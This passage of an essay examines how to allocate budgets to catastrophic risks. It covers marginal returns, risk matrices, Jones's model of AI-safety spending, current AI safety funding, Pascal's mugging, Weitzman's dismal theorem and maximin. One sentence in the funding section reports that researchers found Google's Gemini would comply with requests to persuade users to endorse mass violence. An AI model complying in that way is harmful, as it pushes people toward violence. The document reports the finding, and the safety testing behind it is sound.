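where L′ is the slope of the loss curve and λ is the shared marginal return. A risk should get no money at all if even its first dollar would avert less than λ.

Suppose two risks have expected losses of 100 and 10. Spending x on either one multiplies its loss by e^(−0.5x), so each unit of money removes about 39% of whatever loss is left. The budget is 10. Equal marginal returns require

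50e^(−0.5x₁) = 5e^(−0.5x₂), so x₁ − x₂ = 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.6.

The best split is therefore 7.3 for the larger risk and 2.7 for the smaller, which leaves a total loss of 5.2. A split in proportion to expected loss, 9.1 and 0.9, would leave a loss of 7.4, because the last units spent on the larger risk achieve very little.

The answer changes if the larger risk is hard to reduce. Suppose its loss falls only as e^(−0.02x). At first, each unit of money spent on it averts about 2 units of loss, compared with 5 for the smaller risk. The first 1.8 units of money should therefore all go to the smaller risk, until its marginal return has also fallen to 2. A planner with only one unit should spend nothing on the larger risk. Beyond 1.8 units, nearly all the additional money should go to the larger risk, because its marginal return hardly drops. A planner with 10 units should spend 7.9 on the larger risk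 and 2.1 on the smaller.

We can use the same reasoning to set the size of the budget. In the original example, λ is 1.3 at the best split. If money and losses are in the same units, the next unit of spending averts 1.3 units of loss, so the budget is slightly too small and should grow to about 11, where λ reaches 1.

When losses fall exponentially with spending at rate k, the best amount to spend on a risk with expected loss L is ln(kL)/k, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of L. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 derivation of this limit for information security under broader assumptions, and applies it to controls on AI agents. The best amount is often far below the limit. In the example with an unlimited budget, it is 8% of the expected loss for the larger risk and 32% for the smaller.

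Organisations that rank risks by size and work down the list get much less risk reduction than their budgets could buy. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, compared ways of choosing which risks to reduce by simulating budgets for sets of independent risks. Ranking by formulas such as probability times impact achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction for a given budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with very small budgets.

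Even that better ranking can fail when the safeguards succeed or fail together, as Cox (2009) pointed out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* Suppose a funder can afford two of three research projects, and success in any one would prevent a disaster. Projects A and B each have a 50% chance of success but rest on the same theory, so they both work or both fail. Project C has a 45% chance and rests on a different theory, so its success is independent of theirs. A and B together have a 50% chance of preventing the disaster, while A and C have a 72.5% chance. The funder should therefore choose C and either A or B, even though C ranks lowest.

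### Colour-coded risk matrices

Many organisations place each risk on a matrix instead of estimating marginal returns. The rows show probability, the columns show severity, and each cell has a colour from green to red. The World Health Organization uses such matrices for disease outbreaks and drinking water.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance would. In a simple version of the demonstration, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk is "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is. If severe harms are rarer than mild ones, so that probability and severity always add up to 0.75, every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one. For example, a risk with severity 0.7 and probability 0.05 is medium, with an expected loss of 0.035, while a risk with 0.375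 for both is low, with an expected loss of 0.14.

Redrawing the cells doesn't solve the problem, because risks with the same expected loss lie along a curve, which has to cut across cells with straight edges. The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains Cox's theorem about which colourings make sense. The theorem requires that every red risk be larger than every green one, that a small increase in a risk never move it straight from green to red, and that equal risks share a colour at the extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three requirements. Its left column and bottom row are green, its top right corner is red, and the rest is yellow. The bottom row holds the least likely risks, so they are all green however severe they are, and the matrix is little help in comparing rare catastrophes.

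The problem seems to be milder in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, used Canadian data to place 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit on a matrix. The more severe infections were much rarer, as in Cox's example, but the matrix still ranked them correctly. They found misrankings only after adding invented data points that fitted the same pattern. In the real data, the largest risk in the green category was a thousand times the smallest, which confirmed another of Cox's complaints. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions without letting them drive the outcome.

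A grid can also be used for the less demanding task of choosing a type of response. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts AI risks by urgency and potential consequences. It recommends rapid response for urgent but localised harms, long-term monitoring for slow but widespread ones, and safeguards before release for urgent, widespread and irreversible ones. The rest get routine management. The grid has no numerical thresholds or spending levels, so a government would still have to estimate what its money would achieve.

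### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves any project whose benefit exceeds its cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that this rule fails when projects are big enough to change a whole society's wealth.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless people avert them. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and in the future. People would give up 40% of consumption to avert one of them, so each project passes the test by itself. But they would give up only 60% to avert both. Once they have given up the first 40%, the second project is worth

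(0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 33%

of what remains, which is less than the 35% it costs. They do best by averting one catastrophe and living with the other, though averting both would still be better than averting neither. People who have already made one large sacrifice are poorer, so a further sacrifice hurts them more.

Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add but costs multiply. Let w be the share of consumption people would give up to avert a catastrophe, τ the share it would actually cost, and η their risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Converting both shares into units of wellbeing gives a benefit B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and a cost K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that maximises

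(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)…].

Once society has decided to avert catastrophe 1, averting catastrophe 2 is worthwhile only if its benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, exceeds 1 + B₁. For a standalone project, the ratio only has to exceed 1. Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the others can also lead to the wrong choice. In another example, with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to avert if society averts only one, but the best overall plan is to avert the second and third and leave the first.

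They tried the rule on seven potential catastrophes, using rough estimates that they call speculative:

| Catastrophe | Cost of averting it (% of consumption, permanently) | Would pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Would pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
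| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

All seven pass the ordinary test at both levels of risk aversion, but the best plan leaves out two or three of them. Which ones depends on η, a value that Martin and Pindyck regard as a choice for policymakers.

Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. If averting each catastrophe costs 1.5% of consumption and people would pay 2%, then with η = 2 society should avert only about 17 of them, however many more there are. A programme costing a few billion dollars is far too small for this to matter, but it would matter for AI if governments spent on the scale some economists have proposed.

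### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that people will develop advanced AI, and asks how much of their income they should give up to make it safer. In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption c and risk reduction x. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x); otherwise, the person goes on to enjoy the rest of their life, which is worth V. The best level of spending satisfies the first-order condition

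u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

The left side is the wellbeing lost by consuming one dollar less today. The right side is the drop in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, times the value of future life, discounted by β because it comes later. This is the same marginal rule, with ordinary consumption as the other use of the money.

Jones assumes that spending reduces risk along the curve

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

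where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α is how effective the money is. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. The best spending comes out at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. If the people of one future generation count as well, it rises to 29.5%.

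Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2%, the removable share from between 0% and 100%, and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 33% isn't the probability that spending is pointless. A government also has to pick one amount without knowing which run resembles the real world, and the best single amount isn't generally the average of the best amounts across the runs.

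It is best to spend nothing on a risk when even the first dollar would avert less than a dollar of expected loss. That can happen because the risk is tiny, because little of it is removable, or because nobody knows how to remove it cheaply. In Jones's equations, the best spending falls from 15.8% to zero if the money is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, if the removable share of the risk is one-fifth as large, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Someone who argues for spending nothing on these grounds isn't dismissing the risk, and may still favour research into better methods, which the model doesn't treat separately.

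However, the headline percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. Jones estimates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes two thirds of that risk, so the cost is nearly four times the benefit. The cause seems to be that the equation measures spending in ten-year blocks of GDP but the value of life in single years of consumption. If both are measured in single years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case averts about 42 cents of expected loss, so the best spending is zero. Spending 15.8% would then be best if the risk were 10%.

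Large spending can still be reasonable after this correction. With a 1% risk, spending 1% of GDP a year is about right if spending a full year's GDP would remove 87% of the removable risk instead of half. If one future generation counts, the baseline answer is to spend about 2.7% of GDP. But the simulations use the same equation, so their average is too high and too few of them recommend spending nothing.

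### How much risk reduction money can buy

The conclusion depends heavily on how effective the spending would be, and Jones had no data on that. Commenters on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) focused on this gap. One thought that a sudden $100 billion a year might make things worse, since many people who work on AI risk already believe that others in the field are increasing it. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper, argued that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI development dramatically, and that its economic value is too high for that to happen. If Gans is right, safety mainly requires people to give up benefits from AI, and funding research would do little to reduce the risk.

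Jones's assumption could also be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars. It starts from the effect of spending a whole year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, and extends the same smooth curve down to small sums. On that curve, the first $1 billion lowers the probability of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. At $10 million a life, saving 340 million Americans is worth $3.4 quadrillion, so $1 billion is well spent if it lowers the probability by more than 1 in 3.4 million. A few good safety techniques or tests might easily exceed that threshold, but nobody has shown whether they would. The case for spending the next billion dollars is therefore largely separate from the case for spending several percent of GDP.

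Another commenter compared AI safety with charities that save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. To save as many people alive today per dollar, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to avert 200,000 expected deaths, which means lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 40,000. This test is much harder to pass than the one that values American lives at $10 million each. A government spending on its own citizens and a charity that values everyone equally could therefore reach different decisions from the same estimate of how much the work reduces the risk.

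Jones also compares AI risk to the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might seem reasonable. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. The comparison also provides little evidence that spending to reduce AI risk would be effective, because people knew that staying at home would reduce infections but have no equally reliable measure against a dangerous AI.

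Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of the paper, agrees that society should invest significantly but adds that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone, so other countries can let it bear the expense. Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a closer parallel. The US has spent about $3 billion on it, by a generous estimate, and may have lowered the chance of a fatal impact over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is roughly $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. This is evidence of what governments will pay, which may differ from what they should pay. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

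In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner reach even larger numbers than Jones. They consider a 1% chance that AI causes extinction immediately and a 1% chance that it does so 50 years later. They estimate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid these risks, and conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payment buys complete safety, so it gives the most that people should pay for a perfect remedy and does not estimate the value of the imperfect ones available.

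### What people spend on AI safety now

Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Spending on AI safety is certainly far below that, though it has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $40 million from the effective altruism movement in 2019 and between $10 million and $50 million in total in 2020. Coefficient Giving, now the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave roughly $400 million in 2025, out of a philanthropic total of about $550 million. That total may reach $1.8 billion in 2026, mainly because Coefficient Giving expects to give about $1 billion and the OpenAI Foundation has started making grants. These totals count some money twice because some funders give through others.

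Counts of philanthropic spending leave out what AI companies and governments spend. Some also count only research on advanced AI and existential risk, which excludes work on discrimination or ordinary software security. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unsigned wiki page, guesses that in 2025 the leading AI companies spent $400–700 million on safety, governments $100–200 million and universities $50–100 million. Its guess for philanthropy, $150–250 million, is well below what Coefficient Giving alone gave, so its other guesses may be just as inaccurate. If those other guesses are right, they bring the 2025 total to between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion. One percent of US GDP is about 200 to 300 times as much.

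Company spending on safety is also hard to define. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Much of a company's safety budget is computing power, which it could otherwise use to serve customers or build stronger models. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI.

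Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out where additional computing power for safety should come from. In the starting scenario, a company uses 50% of its computing power for research on stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months. Taking computing power from customers reduces their service somewhat but doesn't change when each new capability arrives. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time, but also prolongs the danger at each stage and delays the benefits of the finished system.

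Gan compares taking computing power for safety work from customers with taking it from capability research, by how much danger each removes for a given loss of service. Taking it from customers removes more danger if they could quickly use most of the computing power freed when capability research ends, so that their share rises above about 64%. Otherwise, taking it from capability research removes more. The same is true if capability research uses more than 64% of computing power to begin with, and according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing was for purposes other than serving paying customers. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received in those 18 months, and the company does most of the extra safety work early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Gan took the starting risks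 from judgements in a published scenario, so these reductions illustrate the model.

Money is useful only if there are people and projects to spend it on. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, the forum user PierreChuzeville (2026) modelled what would happen if Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation began giving on a large scale. In the base case, $6.84 billion a year is available from 2028, but the AI safety field can use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly in the first year. About $20 billion is still unspent at the end of 2032, and the field can absorb the full yearly amount from 2033. PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and some of its figures already look low. It puts total giving in 2027 at $0.41 billion, less than half of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to give in 2026, though the model uses a strict definition of AI safety.

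If the field can absorb money only slowly, the marginal return on funding falls steeply within a year and recovers as more people train and new organisations form. Funders should then spread their grants over several years and pay for training early. Meanwhile, some small gaps remain cheap to fill. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants totalling a little over $1 million. One gave $63,000 to a group that built a common format for comparing safety tests of different models, and the US government's AI testing centre has adopted the format. Another gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a research group that had found that Google's Gemini would comply with requests to persuade users to endorse mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed the problem, Google cut Gemini's rate of compliance by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge doesn't estimate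 how much expected loss any of the grants averts, which a funder would need to know to compare them with other uses of the money.

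## Very small probabilities of very large losses

The marginal rule requires a finite expected loss. Some risks don't have one, because the loss grows faster than its probability shrinks. Suppose a country has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a disaster costing $1 million, which adds $100,000 to its expected loss. If disasters ten times as large are one-twentieth as likely, each larger size adds half as much as the one before, and the total comes to $200,000. If they are one-fifth as likely, each larger size adds twice as much. A disaster costing $1 quadrillion then has a yearly probability of about 1 in 20 million, yet it accounts for about half of the expected loss from all disasters up to that size, and including the next size up roughly doubles the total.

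If a given amount of money reduces every disaster's probability by about the same proportion, a planner who follows expected losses will give most of the budget to the largest disaster anyone has thought of, which is usually also the one with the weakest evidence. There are several ways to prevent this, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Pascal's mugging

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution. Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres. Pascal wants to maximise expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life. He values every extra day equally, without limit. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise, however large, at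 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. The expected gain is 100 days and the wallet is worth one, so Pascal hands it over.

Pascal does better earlier in the dialogue. He gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money, but when the offer rises to 2,000 times, he says the chance is much lower. His later mistake is to name one probability that covers every possible promise. If the probability fell at least in proportion to the size of the promise, a larger promise would never be more attractive.

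Pascal could also reply that some other magician might reward him just as richly for keeping the wallet. With no evidence for either story, the two would cancel out. But they cancel only if the evidence is exactly balanced, and with stakes this large, even slight evidence for the mugger's story would make handing over the wallet the better bet.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A similar problem arises in economics, without any magic. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people should give up today to provide one extra, certain unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The poorer people are by then, the more the extra unit is worth to them. In the model, its value is proportional to

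C^(−η),

where C is future consumption relative to today's and η is risk aversion, as in Martin and Pindyck's rule. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it.

The theorem assumes that people don't know how widely the possible outcomes spread and have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. It also assumes that consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero. If the logarithm of consumption followed a bell curve of known width, ruin would be so unlikely that the average value of the extra unit would be finite. But when people have to estimate the width, they should use a curve with fatter tails, which makes extreme outcomes much more likely. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls only as a power of the size of the shock (on the logarithmic scale),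 while the value of the extra unit grows exponentially. This growth eventually outweighs the falling probability, however much data people have, so the average is infinite.

Weitzman does not take the infinity literally. The model puts a floor under consumption, at the point where civilisation ends, and sets it using a version of the value of a statistical life. Call this S, measured in multiples of one person's yearly consumption. For an ordinary life, S is about 100, and Weitzman thinks it is presumably much higher for a whole civilisation. With η = 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability q of the end of civilisation is

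qS / (1 + qS).

If q is 0.5%, people would give up 33% of their consumption when S is 100, 83% when it is 1,000 and 98% when it is 10,000. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer depends heavily on S, whose value nobody knows.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. One is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when the cost of removing them is enormous.

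The other assumption is that the tails are fat enough. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and at a separate set of consumption disasters. How quickly larger falls became rarer suggested that the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were about 4 or more, which Nordhaus considers higher than normal. But that threshold is close to values economists use, since Martin and Pindyck used 4 as their higher value. The data also come from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world could still trade with them or send aid, so a global collapse might be worse than any of the recorded cases.

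*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009) had already answered an earlier version of these objections. Weitzman was more committed to the basic idea than to the mathematics, and pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate model used the same kind of utility function. Weitzman roughly estimated a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C, and thought that even 2% would be disturbing. These figures now look too high. In 2021 the UN's climate panel judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2 to 5 °C of warming, although its measure leaves out some slow feedbacks that Weitzman included.

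Nordhaus also noticed that the theorem does not include policies. If nobody can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, then by the marginal rule they should not affect how much to spend on asteroid defence, however much they add to the expected loss.

Nordhaus gives a way to check whether remote possibilities are distorting a decision. A city could work out how far buildings must be from a fault line, first counting only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then including those with a 0.1% chance, then 0.01%. If the distance settles at around 100 metres, the city can safely ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best rule, and the city will have to justify its choice in some other way.

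### Beckstead and Thomas's paradox

Refusing to let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes decide anything also has a drawback, because it can mean turning down a deal that looks excellent. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an example. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%, then for one for 100 years at 99.8%, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, because it multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life, with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night. To avoid ending up with that ticket, the person would have to refuse one of the swaps.

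Any way of ranking gambles must therefore have at least one of these features:

- Recklessness: it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something good enough.
- Timidity: at some point it rejects a slightly less likely prize, however much larger the prize is.
- Non-transitivity: it can rank B above A and C above B without ranking C above A.

The paradox also applies to losses. A reckless government would accept a certain disaster, however bad, to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. A timid government would sometimes risk a disaster a trillion times worse than the alternative because it was very slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially hard to defend, because extra years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

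Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If it is reckless, it will probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value rather than on building a very good society. Reckless people can also prefer a gamble to every prize it could pay. An example is the St Petersburg gamble, which has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so they would trade any prize they won for another chance to play.

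Non-transitive preferences can be circular, so that someone pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what they started with. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept such preferences, but they think the problems with the alternatives could reasonably make readers more sympathetic to them.

Being unsure whether value has an upper limit may not prevent recklessness. Suppose someone thinks that it probably does, but gives a 1% chance to a theory on which it doesn't. If they weight each theory's utilities by its probability and add them up, the total has no upper limit either, because 1% of an unlimited quantity is unlimited. They will then act recklessly even though they believe that recklessness is probably wrong.

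### Cut-offs, caps and priors

One remedy is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. This lets one dismiss the mugger, but the result depends on how one describes the risk. With a cut-off of 1 in a million, a safety officer could ignore a danger with a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each day, but could not ignore the same danger over a year, when the chance is about 1 in 27,000. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about good outcomes. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, so someone following the rule might ignore all of them.

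One way to repair the rule of ignoring very small probabilities is to ignore only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties. The repaired rule still gives strange results near the cut-off. It ranks saving one life with a probability just above the cut-off ahead of saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it.

A cap on how good or bad an outcome can be also justifies refusing the mugger. If nothing counts as worse than a billion deaths, a threat with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion counts for less than a millionth of one death, whatever the mugger threatens to do. But if a disaster was already going to kill a billion people, a government using this cap would see no reason to stop it from killing 8 billion. Letting value approach a limit gradually avoids this sudden cutoff, but it makes decisions depend on far-off events that have nothing to do with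 them. If enough good lives had already existed in remote galaxies, total value would be near its limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would hardly count.

The remaining option is to adjust the estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). A donor starts with a prior, which is a view of how much good such projects usually do, and moves away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and a new estimate e has a standard error of t, and both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

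(m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²).

Suppose projects usually avert about one death for a given sum, with a standard deviation of one. A careful study finds that project A averts 10 deaths, with a standard error of 1. A rough argument suggests that project B averts 1,000, with a standard error of 1,000. The adjusted estimates are 5.5 deaths for A and 1.001 for B, so the donor should choose A.

Unlike the other remedies, adjusting towards a prior lets better evidence change the answer. If a good study confirmed the figure for project B, the figure's standard error would fall and the donor would switch. But when evidence is scarce, the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. A bell-shaped prior would have made smallpox vaccination look too good to be true, while a prior with fatter tails would reduce a large estimate less. People have little experience from which to form a prior about an unprecedented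 danger, which is the same difficulty that produces Weitzman's theorem.

### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Unlike these remedies, maximin doesn't require any idea of the probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses the rule for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give their probabilities. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B, which seems sensible if the probabilities are unknown. But if A were almost certain to pay $100 and B almost certain to end in a slap, A might be the better choice.

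The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin made sense only when the chooser cannot reliably estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes the mugger. The choice to keep AI systems out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons may fit these conditions. Including them might gain a few minutes of warning time, but the worst case is nuclear war, and nobody has a good estimate of its probability.

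People sometimes defend much broader restrictions by appealing to a strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. It would rule out nuclear power because of possible accidents, and the coal plants that would replace it because of air pollution and climate change. It would rule out selling a new drug that might have dangerous side effects, and withholding the drug from patients who might die without it. People often overlook this because they notice the dangers of only one option. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the European Commission's version, because it requires officials to examine the consequences of both acting and not acting.

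Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a narrower principle of taking precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and that politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of precautions come now and the benefits much later. He also relies on the distinction between risks with known probabilities and dangers whose probabilities are unknown. Even then, according to the 2024 paper, eliminating the worst case can create serious costs and risks, some also of unknown probability, or mean giving up very large benefits.

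A general halt to AI development does not clearly meet Rawls's conditions, because many people care a great deal about what AI might provide, such as new medicines. A halt also carries its own risk of catastrophe, since a world without advanced AI might suffer a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop. If extinction is possible either way, maximin cannot settle the choice, and one has to judge whether extinction is more likely with a halt or without one.

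Maximin is unnecessary if people can at least put limits on the benefits and costs. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth having even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall.

### Whether AI risk is a case of this kind

Critics sometimes compare worrying about AI catastrophe to paying Pascal's mugger. The comparison fails if the probability is anywhere near what many experts believe. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case for spending more on preventing global catastrophes by counting only people who are alive today. They rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for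 a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 83%.

That leaves a 17% chance of catastrophe over the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. An average American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

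Jones values a life at $10 million. At that value, a $100 billion programme to protect Americans would be worth its cost if it removed even 1/300 of this 1% risk.

The estimates could be much too high. AI accounts for more than half of the total, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative. Some of the existential catastrophes Ord includes would also leave most people alive but permanently disempowered, so they should not count as deaths. But even a tenth of Ord's AI figure implies a risk of nearly 0.06% per decade for each American, or about 190,000 expected deaths. That is more than half the risk from car accidents. Governments regulate much smaller risks, so someone who rejects Ord's estimate can still think AI risk deserves a serious response.

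The probability that any one person's work prevents a catastrophe may still be tiny. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* compares such work to voting in an election, which few people regard as a case of Pascal's mugging. If a million people each lower the probability of extinction by one in a billion, together they lower it by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents 8 million deaths in expectation. Each contribution is small because many people share the work, and the danger itself need not be far-fetched. The comparison assumes that the work helps, and the funder has to show that it does.

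Shulman and Thornley contrast their argument with the longtermist one, which gives great weight to the people who could live in the distant future. If there could be 10 quadrillion of them, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives. A government that reasoned this way would impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept it. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. They would have governments fund extra measures for the far future, such as refuges to help civilisation recover, when present citizens are willing to pay for them.

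The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the far future is worth so much in the first place. In a simple model from *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), every century of human survival has value v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r,

so if the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f adds only f × v. A 10% reduction is worth a tenth of a century, and eliminating the risk entirely is worth one century, whether r is high or low. The reason is that people who survive this century still face the same danger in the next one.

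Reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. For humanity to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to average about 1 in 14 million a century. Thorstad finds the arguments for this hypothesis unconvincing. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that well-known calculations of the value of reducing risk ignore the dangers of later centuries and don't adequately account for how populations grow and shrink.

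These criticisms weaken the longtermist argument but not the argument from people now alive. Defenders of the longtermist argument can reply that the time of perils hypothesis might be true. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and that if it is, humanity can expect 10 million more centuries after surviving this one. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth about 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in Thorstad's model. But nearly all of that value comes from the 1 in 1,000 chance, so the argument again depends on a small probability of an enormous stake. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger exploits this kind of reasoning in a quiet pub. The mugger claims no magic powers and asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, citing plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will change it.

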